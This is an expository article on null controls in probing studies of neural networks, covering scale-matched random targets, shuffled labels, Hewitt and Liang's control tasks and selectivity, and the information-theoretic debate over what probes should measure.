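# Random-value and scale-matched controls in probing studies: telling an encoded quantity from a chance correlation

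## What a probing study measures and what a null control is for

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations, and researchers can record every intermediate number. A probing study tests whether some of those numbers carry information about a quantity the researcher has chosen, such as the part of speech of a word, the energy of a simulated spring or the truth of a sentence. The result is usually a score, such as a correlation or an accuracy. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experiment with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low.

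A probe's score can't be interpreted without something to compare it with. Some researchers compare it with the score they would get by always guessing the most common answer, and others use human performance as a ceiling. In a null control, the researcher repeats the analysis after removing, by construction, any relation between the network's numbers and the quantity being probed for. The resulting score shows how well the method does when no such relation exists.

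### A small example

Suppose a network reads a series of numbers one at a time and predicts the next. Keeping a running average might help with the prediction, and a researcher wants to know whether the network computes one. If the network reads 4, 7, 1 and 8, the running averages are 4, 5.5, 4 and 5. These averages are the target quantity, which is the number (in other studies, the label) that the researcher looks for inside the network.

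A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, researchers often record activations from the residual stream, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector can have thousands of entries. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the vector at any layer as the vector for the input plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

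The simplest thing to compare with the running average is a single entry, or coordinate. If one coordinate takes the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 as the network reads the four numbers, it rises by 0.2 for every rise of 1 in the average, so the two are perfectly correlated. The network could also spread the average over many coordinates, and then the researcher has to look for a direction, which is a weighted sum of coordinates. Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one recognizable thing, whereas single coordinates often respond to several unrelated things.

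Here, a feature is any coordinate, direction or SAE unit that a researcher tests against a quantity. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for structures that also affect the network's behavior when someone changes them. The looser sense is enough for testing whether two sets of numbers are correlated.

Testing features one at a time has an alternative, which is to train a probe: a model that takes in the whole activation vector h and predicts the target. A linear probe computes

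q̂ = w·h + b

where q̂ is the prediction, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Some researchers use probes with hidden layers of their own, which can pick up more complicated relations.

### How researchers score a match

For a single feature, the usual score is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If a₁, …, aₙ are the activations, q₁, …, qₙ the target values, and ā and q̄ their means, then

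r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1, and the coordinate above scores exactly 1. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) take the absolute value in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, so a coordinate that falls as the target rises counts as much as one that rises with it.

For a probe that predicts a number, the usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the mean:

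R² = 1 − Σ(qᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. It is negative when a probe does worse than that on data it has not seen. *Where meaning lives* (2026) tested whether language models encode human ratings of words. Its probes trained on randomly shuffled ratings had an R² between −0.58 and −0.01, so chance performance in that study was below zero.

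Held-out testing means fitting the probe on one part of the data and scoring it on another. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) needed held-out testing because its probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples to learn from. Such a probe can fit its training examples perfectly whether or not the activations carry any signal, so its training accuracy is not evidence of one. The researchers split the examples into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four. The two classes had 42 and 58 examples, so always guessing the larger class would have been right 58% of the time. They averaged the accuracy over the two classes to bring chance back to 50%.

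Even on held-out data, a score can beat chance by luck. To judge how much luck it would take, the researcher states a null hypothesis, the claim that the relation is absent (here, that the activations carry no information about the running average). Running a null control many times, with fresh random numbers each time, gives a null distribution: the range of scores that turn up when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the real one under that hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard estimate from B null draws:

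p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the real score) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen cutoff for any number of draws, but a test with few draws is coarse. With B draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.0099 for 100 draws and 0.048 for 20. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows a small language model through its training, uses 20 draws per control, so a result reaches p ≤ 0.05 only if it beats all 20.

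A null control assumes that the null draws match the real analysis in every respect except the relation being tested. Most problems with null controls arise when this assumption fails.

### Four ways a high score can mislead

Unrelated numbers correlate a little in any finite sample, and they can correlate strongly in a small one. With four pairs of independent, normally distributed numbers, every value of r between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so about one unrelated coordinate in ten would have a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value. The perfect match in the example is therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed.

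Testing many coordinates makes chance correlations more likely to turn up. A researcher who tests 8,192 coordinates and keeps those with p < 0.05 should expect to keep about 410 even if none is related to the target. *Dead Salmons*, a 2025 paper, takes its name from a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found spots in the scan that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *Dead Salmons* reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, and the main directions of variation in each layer were correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing.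 According to the paper, a standard correction for multiple tests should remove these.

Researchers can use a random target to detect a correlation that is strong only because they searched many candidates, provided they repeat the whole search for every random draw. Comparing the best of 8,192 real correlations with a single random one doesn't test for this, because the best of 8,192 would usually be stronger by chance alone.

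After a thousand numbers, each new number moves the running average by only a thousandth of the gap between them, so the average drifts slowly. Some coordinates may also drift slowly, such as one that rises with the count of numbers read so far. Over one long series, two slow drifts will often correlate, positively or negatively, even when they are unrelated.

Independent series can be strongly correlated by chance, which statisticians call nonsense correlation. The textbook case is a pair of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Xie and Zhu (2026) report in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that the Pearson correlation between two such walks has a variance of about 0.241 in the limit of long series. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.49, so correlations of 0.5 in either direction are ordinary. Using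 longer series does not reduce this spread, because a long random walk is statistically like a short one stretched out.

Replacing the values with their ranks does not help much either. Xie and Zhu calculate a standard deviation of 0.471 for Spearman's rank correlation, while under the conventional test, any correlation beyond 0.044 is significant at 2,000 observations. More data makes false positives more common, because the spread of the actual correlations stays the same while the spread assumed in the test shrinks, as *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships* (2024) points out for the same situation in neuroscience.

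A target made of independent random numbers does not expose a chance correlation caused by drift. The random numbers have no drift, so they correlate only weakly with a drifting coordinate, and the real target beats them easily. Shuffling the target's own values fails for the same reason. Xie and Zhu show that unrestricted permutation tests based on rank correlations also end up rejecting independence almost every time. The random target therefore has to drift too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) achieves this by moving whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which leaves each sequence's course over time intact.

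When a probe is very flexible, a high score may reflect what the probe can learn more than what the network encodes. Testing on held-out data catches a probe that has only memorized its training examples, but it is less effective when the same items, such as words, appear in both the training and test data. A probe that has memorized an answer for each word will score well on new sentences made of those words. A random target detects this memorization if each word keeps the same random answer in training and testing. The probe can then succeed only by memorizing, so its score measures how much memorization the setup allows.

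A random target misses a subtler version of this problem. The running average is a weighted sum of the numbers in the series. If the residual stream merely holds copies of those numbers, even a linear probe can do the averaging itself and predict the average accurately on new series, although the network never computed it. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that someone can compute from the activations and one that the network encodes in them. A random target can't test for this difference, because nothing can compute random numbers from the input. The probe fails on the control and succeeds on the real target, the same pattern a researcher would hope to see if the network did keep a running average.

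In the four-number example, the latest number (4, 7, 1, 8) correlates with the running average at 0.84, so a coordinate that simply copied the latest number would seem to track the average fairly well. Random numbers can't expose this mistake, because they are unrelated to the latest number too. The coordinate beats the control by a wide margin because its correlation with the average is real, but the researcher is wrong to conclude that it encodes the average.

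Data in which the usual correlation between two quantities doesn't hold helps show which one a probe detects. For example, language models on average give grammatical sentences a higher probability than their ungrammatical counterparts, so a probe for grammaticality might be detecting probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests this by fitting a probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then scoring it on other sentences. If the probe depended on probability, its accuracy should fall to chance.

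A random target can help rule out other explanations for a probe's success if it is matched to the real target on the relevant properties. *Learning to Read Out* tests whether a model's word vectors reflect categories of meaning. One of its controls replaces each category with random words that match the real members in frequency, length and several other properties, so a probe that relied on word frequency would do equally well on the control. This control can rule out only explanations based on properties the researchers thought to match.

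### What a control should hold fixed

A null control can expose an error only if the source of the error is still present after the researcher has broken the relation being tested. *Dead Salmons* lists several ways to break it, from shuffling the labels to randomizing all or part of the network's weights, and asks researchers to report which they used, since each answers a different question. There are four views on what a control should keep. The first is that it should keep the target's scale. Song and colleagues, for example, replaced energy with random values of similar size to check that the activations were not just capturing numbers of that magnitude. Researchers who worry about the probe keep its design and training the same but give it a control task, whose answers are randomly assigned so that the probe can solve it only by memorizing. Those who worry about the network keep its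 architecture and randomize its weights, which shows how much of the probe's score does not depend on the network's training. The fourth view, for data that unfold over time or fall into groups, is that the random target must vary over time and across groups as the real one does.

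## Random values drawn at the scale of the target: the energy study

Song and colleagues used scale-matched random values to check whether a language model encodes energy while it forecasts the motion of a physical system. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B a written record of a simulated system's motion so far and had it continue the record. The model had not been trained on this task, so it had to find the pattern in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Its forecasts became more accurate as the record got longer.

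### The forecasting task

The main system consists of three masses in a line, joined by two springs. Its total energy is

E = ½m₁v₁² + ½m₂v₂² + ½m₃v₃² + ½k₁(l₁ − d₁)² + ½k₂(l₂ − d₂)²

where m and v are the mass and velocity of each body, and k, l and d are the stiffness, natural length and current length of each spring. The first three terms are the kinetic energy and the last two are the potential energy. Energy passes back and forth between the two kinds, but there is no friction to remove any, so the total stays the same throughout a trajectory (one simulated run). It differs between trajectories because the researchers drew new masses, springs and starting conditions at random for each one.

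Energy is an interesting target because it never appears in the prompt, so a coordinate that follows it would have to combine several quantities. A coordinate that follows the position of a mass, by contrast, could be copying a number the model has just read.

According to the first version of their paper, Song and colleagues turned the motion into text by rescaling each position or velocity series separately, keeping three digits after the decimal point and then dropping the point. The values −1.348, −0.74 and −0.054 become "-1348, -740, -54", and the model processes each digit as a separate token.

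The rescaling removes some of the information about energy. Doubling every velocity and every displacement from rest makes the energy four times as large but leaves the rescaled text the same, so the model can't work out the original system's energy from the prompt. A coordinate could still correlate with energy across trajectories if energy tends to correlate with something the text preserves, such as oscillation frequency. Stiffer springs store more energy for the same stretch and make the masses oscillate faster.

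### The search and its random control

A delimiter, such as a comma, separates each number in the text from the next. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the delimiter before each predicted number, when the model has processed everything up to that number but has not begun to write it. They used 20 trajectories per condition and 32 predicted steps per trajectory, which gives 640 readings of each coordinate per condition. In every block (transformer layer), they correlated all 5,120 coordinates with total energy and several other quantities, and looked at the highest correlations.

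The best of 5,120 correlations will look fairly strong even if none of the coordinates is related to energy. Song and colleagues therefore created a second target, R, from random values "at the same scale" as total energy. They ran R through the same pipeline, which again searched 5,120 correlations, and plotted its highest correlations beside those for energy. If the activations only matched numbers of about that size, or if the search alone could produce a good match, R's highest correlations should have been about as strong as energy's.

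In every block, some coordinates correlated with energy, but none correlated comparably with the random values R. The correlations with energy also strengthened as the model received more history. This trend is harder to attribute to the search over coordinates than a single high score would be, because the number of coordinates is the same at every history length.

The size of the difference is hard to judge because the researchers plot the correlations without giving figures in the text. They also don't specify whether they drew a new value of R at every step or one per trajectory, and the public listing of the first version links to no code that would show which. Energy is constant within a trajectory, so a value of R that changed at every step would behave differently from it. Drawing one value per trajectory would make R a much stricter control, because chance correlations are larger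 with 20 independent values than with 640.

### The first version, with sparse autoencoders

Song and colleagues published the first version in August 2025 as *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, and later revised it under a new title. In the first version, they searched the units of sparse autoencoders instead of the raw coordinates of the residual stream. Each autoencoder had 10,240 units, so they searched twice as many units as there were coordinates. They also studied a second system, three pendulums joined by springs.

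The main graphs in the first version show the 100 highest correlations, and an appendix shows similar trends for the highest one and the highest ten. Using 100 features makes the result less dependent on a single chance match. This is only a partial safeguard, because similar features can all match by chance together. However, R went through the same selection and had the same advantage.

In the mass-spring system, the correlations with energy rose as the context grew, while those with R fell. Chance correlations between independent numbers shrink as the sample grows, so we would expect this fall if longer contexts supplied more readings and R took a new value for each one. We would expect it less if R had only one value per trajectory. The fall is at most a hint about how the researchers drew R.

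Energy also had stronger correlations than R in every block for both systems. Its correlations were fairly weak in the lowest blocks, rose sharply toward the middle of the model and then leveled off or declined slightly. The researchers conclude that the middle layers play a crucial role in encoding physical quantities. R is useful for comparing blocks because activations may be easier to match in some blocks than in others, whatever the target, and R's correlations would then be higher in those blocks too. In the pendulum system, the model needed a longer context before features related to kinetic energy appeared, which the researchers attribute to the large difference in scale between kinetic and potential energy. Both versions of the study also test whether the model uses the information in these features, which R was not designed to show.

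### How to make scale-matched random values

The same method works for any numerical target:

1. Describe the scale of the real target, either by its lowest and highest values or by its mean and standard deviation.
2. Draw one random value at that scale for each real value.
3. Run the whole analysis on the random values, with the same activations, the same features and the same score.
4. Summarize the result as in the real analysis, for example by the highest absolute correlation.
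5. Repeat with new random values, and compare the real result with the range of random ones.

Suppose five trajectories have energies of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 13, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4. The researcher has recorded coordinate A, with values of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and coordinate B, with values of 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The table compares the real energies with one draw from each of three kinds of random target.

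| Target | Values | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Highest absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real energy | 2, 4, 6, 10, 13 | 0.88 | −0.31 | 0.88 |
| Uniform between 2 and 13 | 5, 12, 9, 3, 8 | −0.45 | −0.11 | 0.45 |
| Normal, mean 7 and standard deviation 4 | 8, 11, −1, 6, 5 | −0.50 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| Real energies in random order | 6, 2, 13, 4, 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Real energy has the highest score, but three random draws are too few to show that this means anything. Five values can be arranged in only 120 orders, so we can check them all. In 8 of them, including the real order, the correlation with A is at least as strong as the real one, in either direction. If the researcher had planned to look only at A, the p-value would be 8/120, or about 0.07. But the researcher looked at both coordinates and kept the better one, so we must also count the 6 other orders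 in which B's correlation is at least that strong. The correct p-value is therefore 14/120, or about 0.12.

With 640 readings there are far too many orders to list, so a researcher would use a random sample of them. The sample has to be large enough to show how much the random scores vary, and sometimes they vary enormously. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), which compares how language models and human brains represent pleasantness, reports a correlation across 36 model checkpoints (saved copies of trained networks). The researchers recomputed it with 1,000 random directions, each scaled to the same length as the real one. The resulting correlations had a standard deviation of 0.62, so a single random direction could have made almost any result look good or bad. The researchers attribute this spread to the small number of dimensions along which the data really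 varied.

### Choosing between the variants

Uniform values are the simplest to make, and they stay within the range of the real target. But that range depends only on the lowest and highest real values. If the last trajectory in the example had an energy of 100 instead of 13, most of the uniform draws would fall between 10 and 100, where there are no real energies.

Normally distributed values have the right mean and spread on average, but they can include values that are impossible for the real quantity. The energy here can't be negative, but the table contains a −1, and about 4% of draws from that distribution would be negative.

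The normal version extends easily to vectors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) used random activations instead of a random target, drawing them from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as 32,000 real activations. The covariance records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The researchers then pushed the model's activations toward these random points and, for comparison, toward other real activations. The distances were similar in both cases, about 40 on average, so a larger push would not explain a difference in the model's response.

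A permutation control uses the real values and changes only which example each one belongs to, so it preserves their mean, spread, limits and distribution shape without any calculation. The shape can matter when the features are sparse. An SAE unit that is active in just one trajectory will correlate strongly with energy if that trajectory happens to have an extreme energy. Shuffled energies include the same extreme value, so they can produce the same kind of chance correlation, whereas uniform or normal draws may not include a value that extreme.

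Shuffling also helps when the numbers in a target depend on one another. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies language models that read the output of a process with hidden states. The target is a belief vector, which gives the probability that the process is in each state. Its entries must add up to 1, and numbers drawn separately would almost never do so. The researchers were concerned that a flexible enough linear probe might fit any target from the residual stream, so they shuffled whole belief vectors among the training examples, retrained the probe with the same settings and tested it on examples with the correct vectors.

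Other studies of numerical quantities have also used shuffling, and they show that the details matter a lot. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) predicted the activations for an answer from those for the question and the separator between the two. It searched all layers and 30 components and reported the average of the three highest R² scores. It then repeated this with shuffled answers, so the search had an equal chance to inflate both averages. The average was close to 1 with the right answers and close to 0 with the shuffled ones.

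The control is harder to identify in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the model a series of numbers in which a pattern of differences repeats. In one example, a rise of 6 is followed by a fall of 8. When the series later rises by 6 to reach 450, the model should use the earlier fall to predict 442. The researchers trained linear probes to read the difference from the activations at the position where it first occurred. After the seventh layer, R² stabilized above 0.8, while the control probes had negative scores. According to the graph's caption, the control used shuffled labels, but according to the main text, it used activations from another position in the series.

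Shuffling the labels would show what chance can produce, whereas using activations from another position would show whether the information is present there too. The model might well have carried it there, so the second control doesn't guarantee that the relation is absent. In either case, the negative scores are less striking than they look, because a probe with 4,096 weights and only 4,500 training examples scores far below zero by chance. With independent, normally distributed activations and no regularization (a penalty on large weights), its expected R² on new data would be about −10.

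A shuffled target can also serve as a unit of measurement. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tests networks that predict how a physical environment will change. Its probes recover physical variables measured in different units, so their raw errors are not comparable. The researchers express each error as a percentage of the error from a control probe trained on shuffled targets, where 100% means no improvement over the control. Shuffled targets give a probe little to learn beyond their average, so this amounts to comparing the error with the variable's natural spread. However, the control probe receives the true physical state as input instead of the network's activations, so it can't show how well a probe might do by chance from the activations.

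### Why researchers use random values

The main practical advantage of a random target is that it requires little computation. In the energy study, the researchers had already recorded 640 readings of 5,120 coordinates, or about 3.3 million numbers per block. A computer can correlate these with a new random target very quickly, so hundreds of draws are practical. A control that uses an untrained network would require running that network on every prompt and, if the study uses sparse autoencoders, training those again as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) trained a separate autoencoder in each experiment for each of the 80 blocks of Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. They could use a random target without training any more autoencoders.

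Random values also account for the search across features, even if the researcher doesn't know how the features are related. The usual correction for multiple tests divides the p-value cutoff by the number of tests. If half of the 5,120 coordinates were copies of the other half, that correction would still count 5,120 tests and would be stricter than necessary. The copies would not change the highest correlation with a random target, so the control would still give the right threshold. However, the more distinct features a researcher tests, the higher the best random score will tend to be, and the stronger a real relation has to be to exceed it. Demircan and colleagues gave this loss of power as a reason not to search the 8,192 coordinates of Llama's residual stream directly.

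Their own random target shows how far the method can go beyond independent draws. They gave Llama a record of a simple program, or agent, that was learning to cross a grid of 25 squares. The agent kept a Q-value for each possible move, an estimate of the total reward that would follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. After each move it updated the estimate:

Q ← Q + α[r + γ · max Q′ − Q]

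Here r is the reward just received, max Q′ is the highest Q-value available from the next square, γ determines how much future rewards count, and α determines how fast the agent learns. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other move. The researchers wanted to know whether any of the autoencoders' features correlated with these Q-values.

For the control, Demircan and colleagues replaced the rewards with +1 or −1 at random and computed the Q-values an agent would have learned from them. The scale does not match exactly, because random rewards of +1 can follow one another and push a Q-value above +1. In the real task, no move can be worth more than +1, because the agent gets that reward only on reaching the goal, which ends the run. However, the random Q-values build up gradually, one update at a time, unlike independent random numbers. Because the moves are the same, the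 control also retains whatever part of a Q-value depends only on where the agent has been. It is therefore more demanding than R would be if R changed at every step. They still found the highest correlations with the real Q-values throughout the model's blocks. For the bracketed term in the update, which measures how far the outcome differed from the agent's estimate, the real values had the highest correlations in most blocks.

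## Random labels as a test of the probe

When researchers train probes instead of searching single features, the main danger may be that a probe has enough capacity to learn the labels even if the model doesn't encode the quantity. They test for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels.

### How well a linear probe fits noise

The energy study had 640 readings of 5,120 coordinates in each block. Song and colleagues correlated the coordinates with energy one at a time. A linear probe trained on all of them would have 5,120 weights and a constant, so fitting it exactly would mean solving 640 equations with 5,121 unknowns. An exact solution exists whenever the 640 activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This condition doesn't depend on the target, so the probe would reach a training R² of 1 on random values at the same scale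 as well as on energy.

With fewer inputs than examples, the fit to noise is only partial. If a linear probe has d inputs and n training examples, and the target is pure noise, the average training R² is

d / (n − 1)

After we subtract their average, n random labels can vary in n − 1 independent directions. Each input lets the probe match one more direction, and the labels' variance is spread evenly over all of them on average, so a probe with k inputs has an average R² of k/(n − 1). With 640 examples, that is 0.10 for 64 inputs and 0.50 for 320.

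A training R² of 0.50 could therefore reflect either an encoded quantity or a chance correlation. Scoring the probe on new data usually distinguishes the two, unless the same items, such as words, recur in the test data.

### One random label per word

A probe for parts of speech may simply recall the label that each word had in training, instead of reading grammatical information from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that measures how well a probe can do by recall alone. For part-of-speech labels it works as follows:

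1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random for each word, with common labels more likely than rare ones, as in the real data.
3. Give the word that label wherever it occurs, whatever its role in the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels, and score it on held-out sentences.

In "The dog chased the cat", the word "the" might randomly get the label "verb" and "dog" the label "preposition". Every "the" in the data then has the label "verb". Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe's accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

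Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The labels need to be assigned at random to each word rather than to each example. If every occurrence of "the" had a fresh random label, nothing the probe learned in training would help on new sentences. A probe with two weights and a probe with two million would both score at chance, so the control could not be used to distinguish them. Labels randomized for each example are useful for measuring how well a network can fit its training data, and Hewitt and Liang contrast their design with earlier work that used them for this purpose.

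*To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, includes a control that gives each example a random label. Its probes could tell inputs with a normal image from inputs with the image withheld or replaced by noise, with an accuracy of at least 0.99 at the best layer. To rule out that a probe could separate any two groups of inputs this well, the researchers split 1,000 normal inputs into two groups at random and trained the same kind of probe to tell them apart. On held-out inputs, its accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 in the three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53. A random split creates no difference that could carry over to new inputs, so even a very flexible probe should have failed.

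### Accurate probes that are not selective

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained their probes on up to 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-labeled grammar. The table gives results, in percent, for the first of ELMo's two context-sensitive layers. The probes with a hidden layer are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks.

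| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The five probes have almost the same accuracy on parts of speech, but their accuracy on the control task ranges from 64.0% to 93.4%. The large MLP learned thousands of arbitrary labels nearly as well as it learned parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on the latter is weak evidence that ELMo encodes them. The probe could have memorized the real labels, though the control result doesn't prove that it did. Even the linear probe reached 71.2% on the control task, so using a simple probe doesn't rule out memorization.

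Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it didn't improve the MLP's selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units improved it a lot and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real task than to memorize a random one.

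The researchers also trained probes to identify the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For the control, they assigned each distinct word one of three arbitrary rules: it always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Three rules are much easier to memorize than 45 labels, so selectivity on this task isn't comparable with selectivity on parts of speech.

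Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there gain accuracy by using word identity.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, gave each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset a random label and tested seven language models on six languages. Selectivity was positive in every layer for all the languages except Igbo, even though accuracy was generally high. They couldn't use the same control for news topics, which belong to whole articles, or for names, which can span several words, so they compared the models with untrained networks on those tasks. Belinkov likewise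 considers control tasks best suited to properties of single words.

### Permuted numbers and probe error reduction

For numerical targets, researchers need an error measure in place of accuracy. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 3,527 cities from the activations for their names. As a control, they permuted the coordinates among the cities, retrained the probe and measured its average error in kilometers. They did this ten times, took the mean, and computed the

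probe error reduction = 1 − error on the real task / error on the control task

It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe that does no better on real coordinates than on permuted ones, and negative for one that does worse. With Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors that take no account of context, an MLP probe was off by 2,612 km on average. The control probes were off by 7,825 km. The probe error reduction was therefore

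1 − 2,612 / 7,825 = 0.666

or about two-thirds. An error of 2,612 km is still large, and the researchers conclude that the models encode only limited geographic information. When a linear probe predicted the populations of countries from Word2Vec, its error was larger than the control's, and the reduction was −0.242.

Probe error reduction can favor the less accurate probe, as it does in their results for the large version of BERT. A linear probe was off by 3,077 km and an MLP by 3,315 km, yet the MLP had the higher error reduction, at 0.585 against 0.555, because its control error was about 8,000 km and the linear probe's was about 6,900 km. A flexible probe trained on noise tends to guess further from the average, which increases its control error and therefore its error reduction. Selectivity, in contrast, tends to be lower for flexible probes, because flexibility raises control accuracy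 when words recur. Researchers who use probe error reduction to compare probes should therefore report both errors and not just their ratio.

### The case against control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorizing. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, which is how much the activations R reduce our uncertainty about the label T:

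I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before we see the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterward, both in bits. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's average loss (its cross-entropy) can't fall below it. Subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe brings this bound closer to the true value, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. From this point of view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the label or the probe has merely learned the task.

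Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Many words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but in the control each word has just one label. The best solution is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns each word's label from the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at imitating this table. Pimentel and colleagues question penalizing memorization, since learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

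Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often labeled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspected that it was combining separate clues in a way the linear probe couldn't, and so was less faithful to what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same mistakes differently. They point out that the more complex probes made fewer mistakes overall, and they think a less accurate probe is more likely to mislead.

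Their alternative to the control task is a control function, which leaves the labels alone and strips information from the activations. They replaced the activations for each word with a fixed vector for the word itself, so that the context was lost. The gain is the information lost along with it:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where c is the control function. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. Over eleven languages, BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five. For dependency labels it did better in all eleven, but by 12% at most.

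Some of the gains were negative, such as −0.06 bits for Basque, which is impossible in theory because c(R) is computed from R and can't contain more information than R does. The negative values arose because the probes on BERT's activations had not learned the task as well as those on fastText. So the estimates depend on how easily each probe learns its task, a problem similar to the one that led Hewitt and Liang to control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this "ease of extraction" matters and that they have no good definition of it.

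Probing studies need a control because a probe can be accurate without revealing anything about the model. If no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from its activations and then analyze it from scratch. The activations would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT.

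### How the other side can answer

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) draw a different conclusion from this result, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is useful to someone without the key. They suggest instead measuring usable information, which is the information that probes of a chosen kind, such as linear ones, can extract. The limit on the probe is then part of the hypothesis. A researcher who uses a linear probe is testing whether the network has processed its input enough for a weighted sum of its activations to predict the property.

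This also suggests an answer to the question about memorization. Knowing that "dog" is a noun is part of knowing English, but a probe that learns this from the researcher's labels stores it in its own weights, and would do so even if the network supplied only the word's identity.

Hewitt and colleagues don't insist on simple probes, and their new method resembles a control function more than a control task. They train one probe on a baseline together with the activations and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the second score from the first. When the baseline is the word's own vector, the difference measures only what the activations add to it. Subtracting the baseline's score from the score for the activations alone makes ELMo's second layer appear to have less information about parts of speech than its first (0.16 bits against 0.20). With the new method, the layers are closer,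 at 0.20 and 0.22 bits. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from losing information that the word vector already had.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. They write a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, so they consider Hewitt and Liang's distinction valid. Pimentel and colleagues start from the same equation. For them a small KL is simply a sign of a good estimate, so the disagreement is about what to measure and not about the mathematics.

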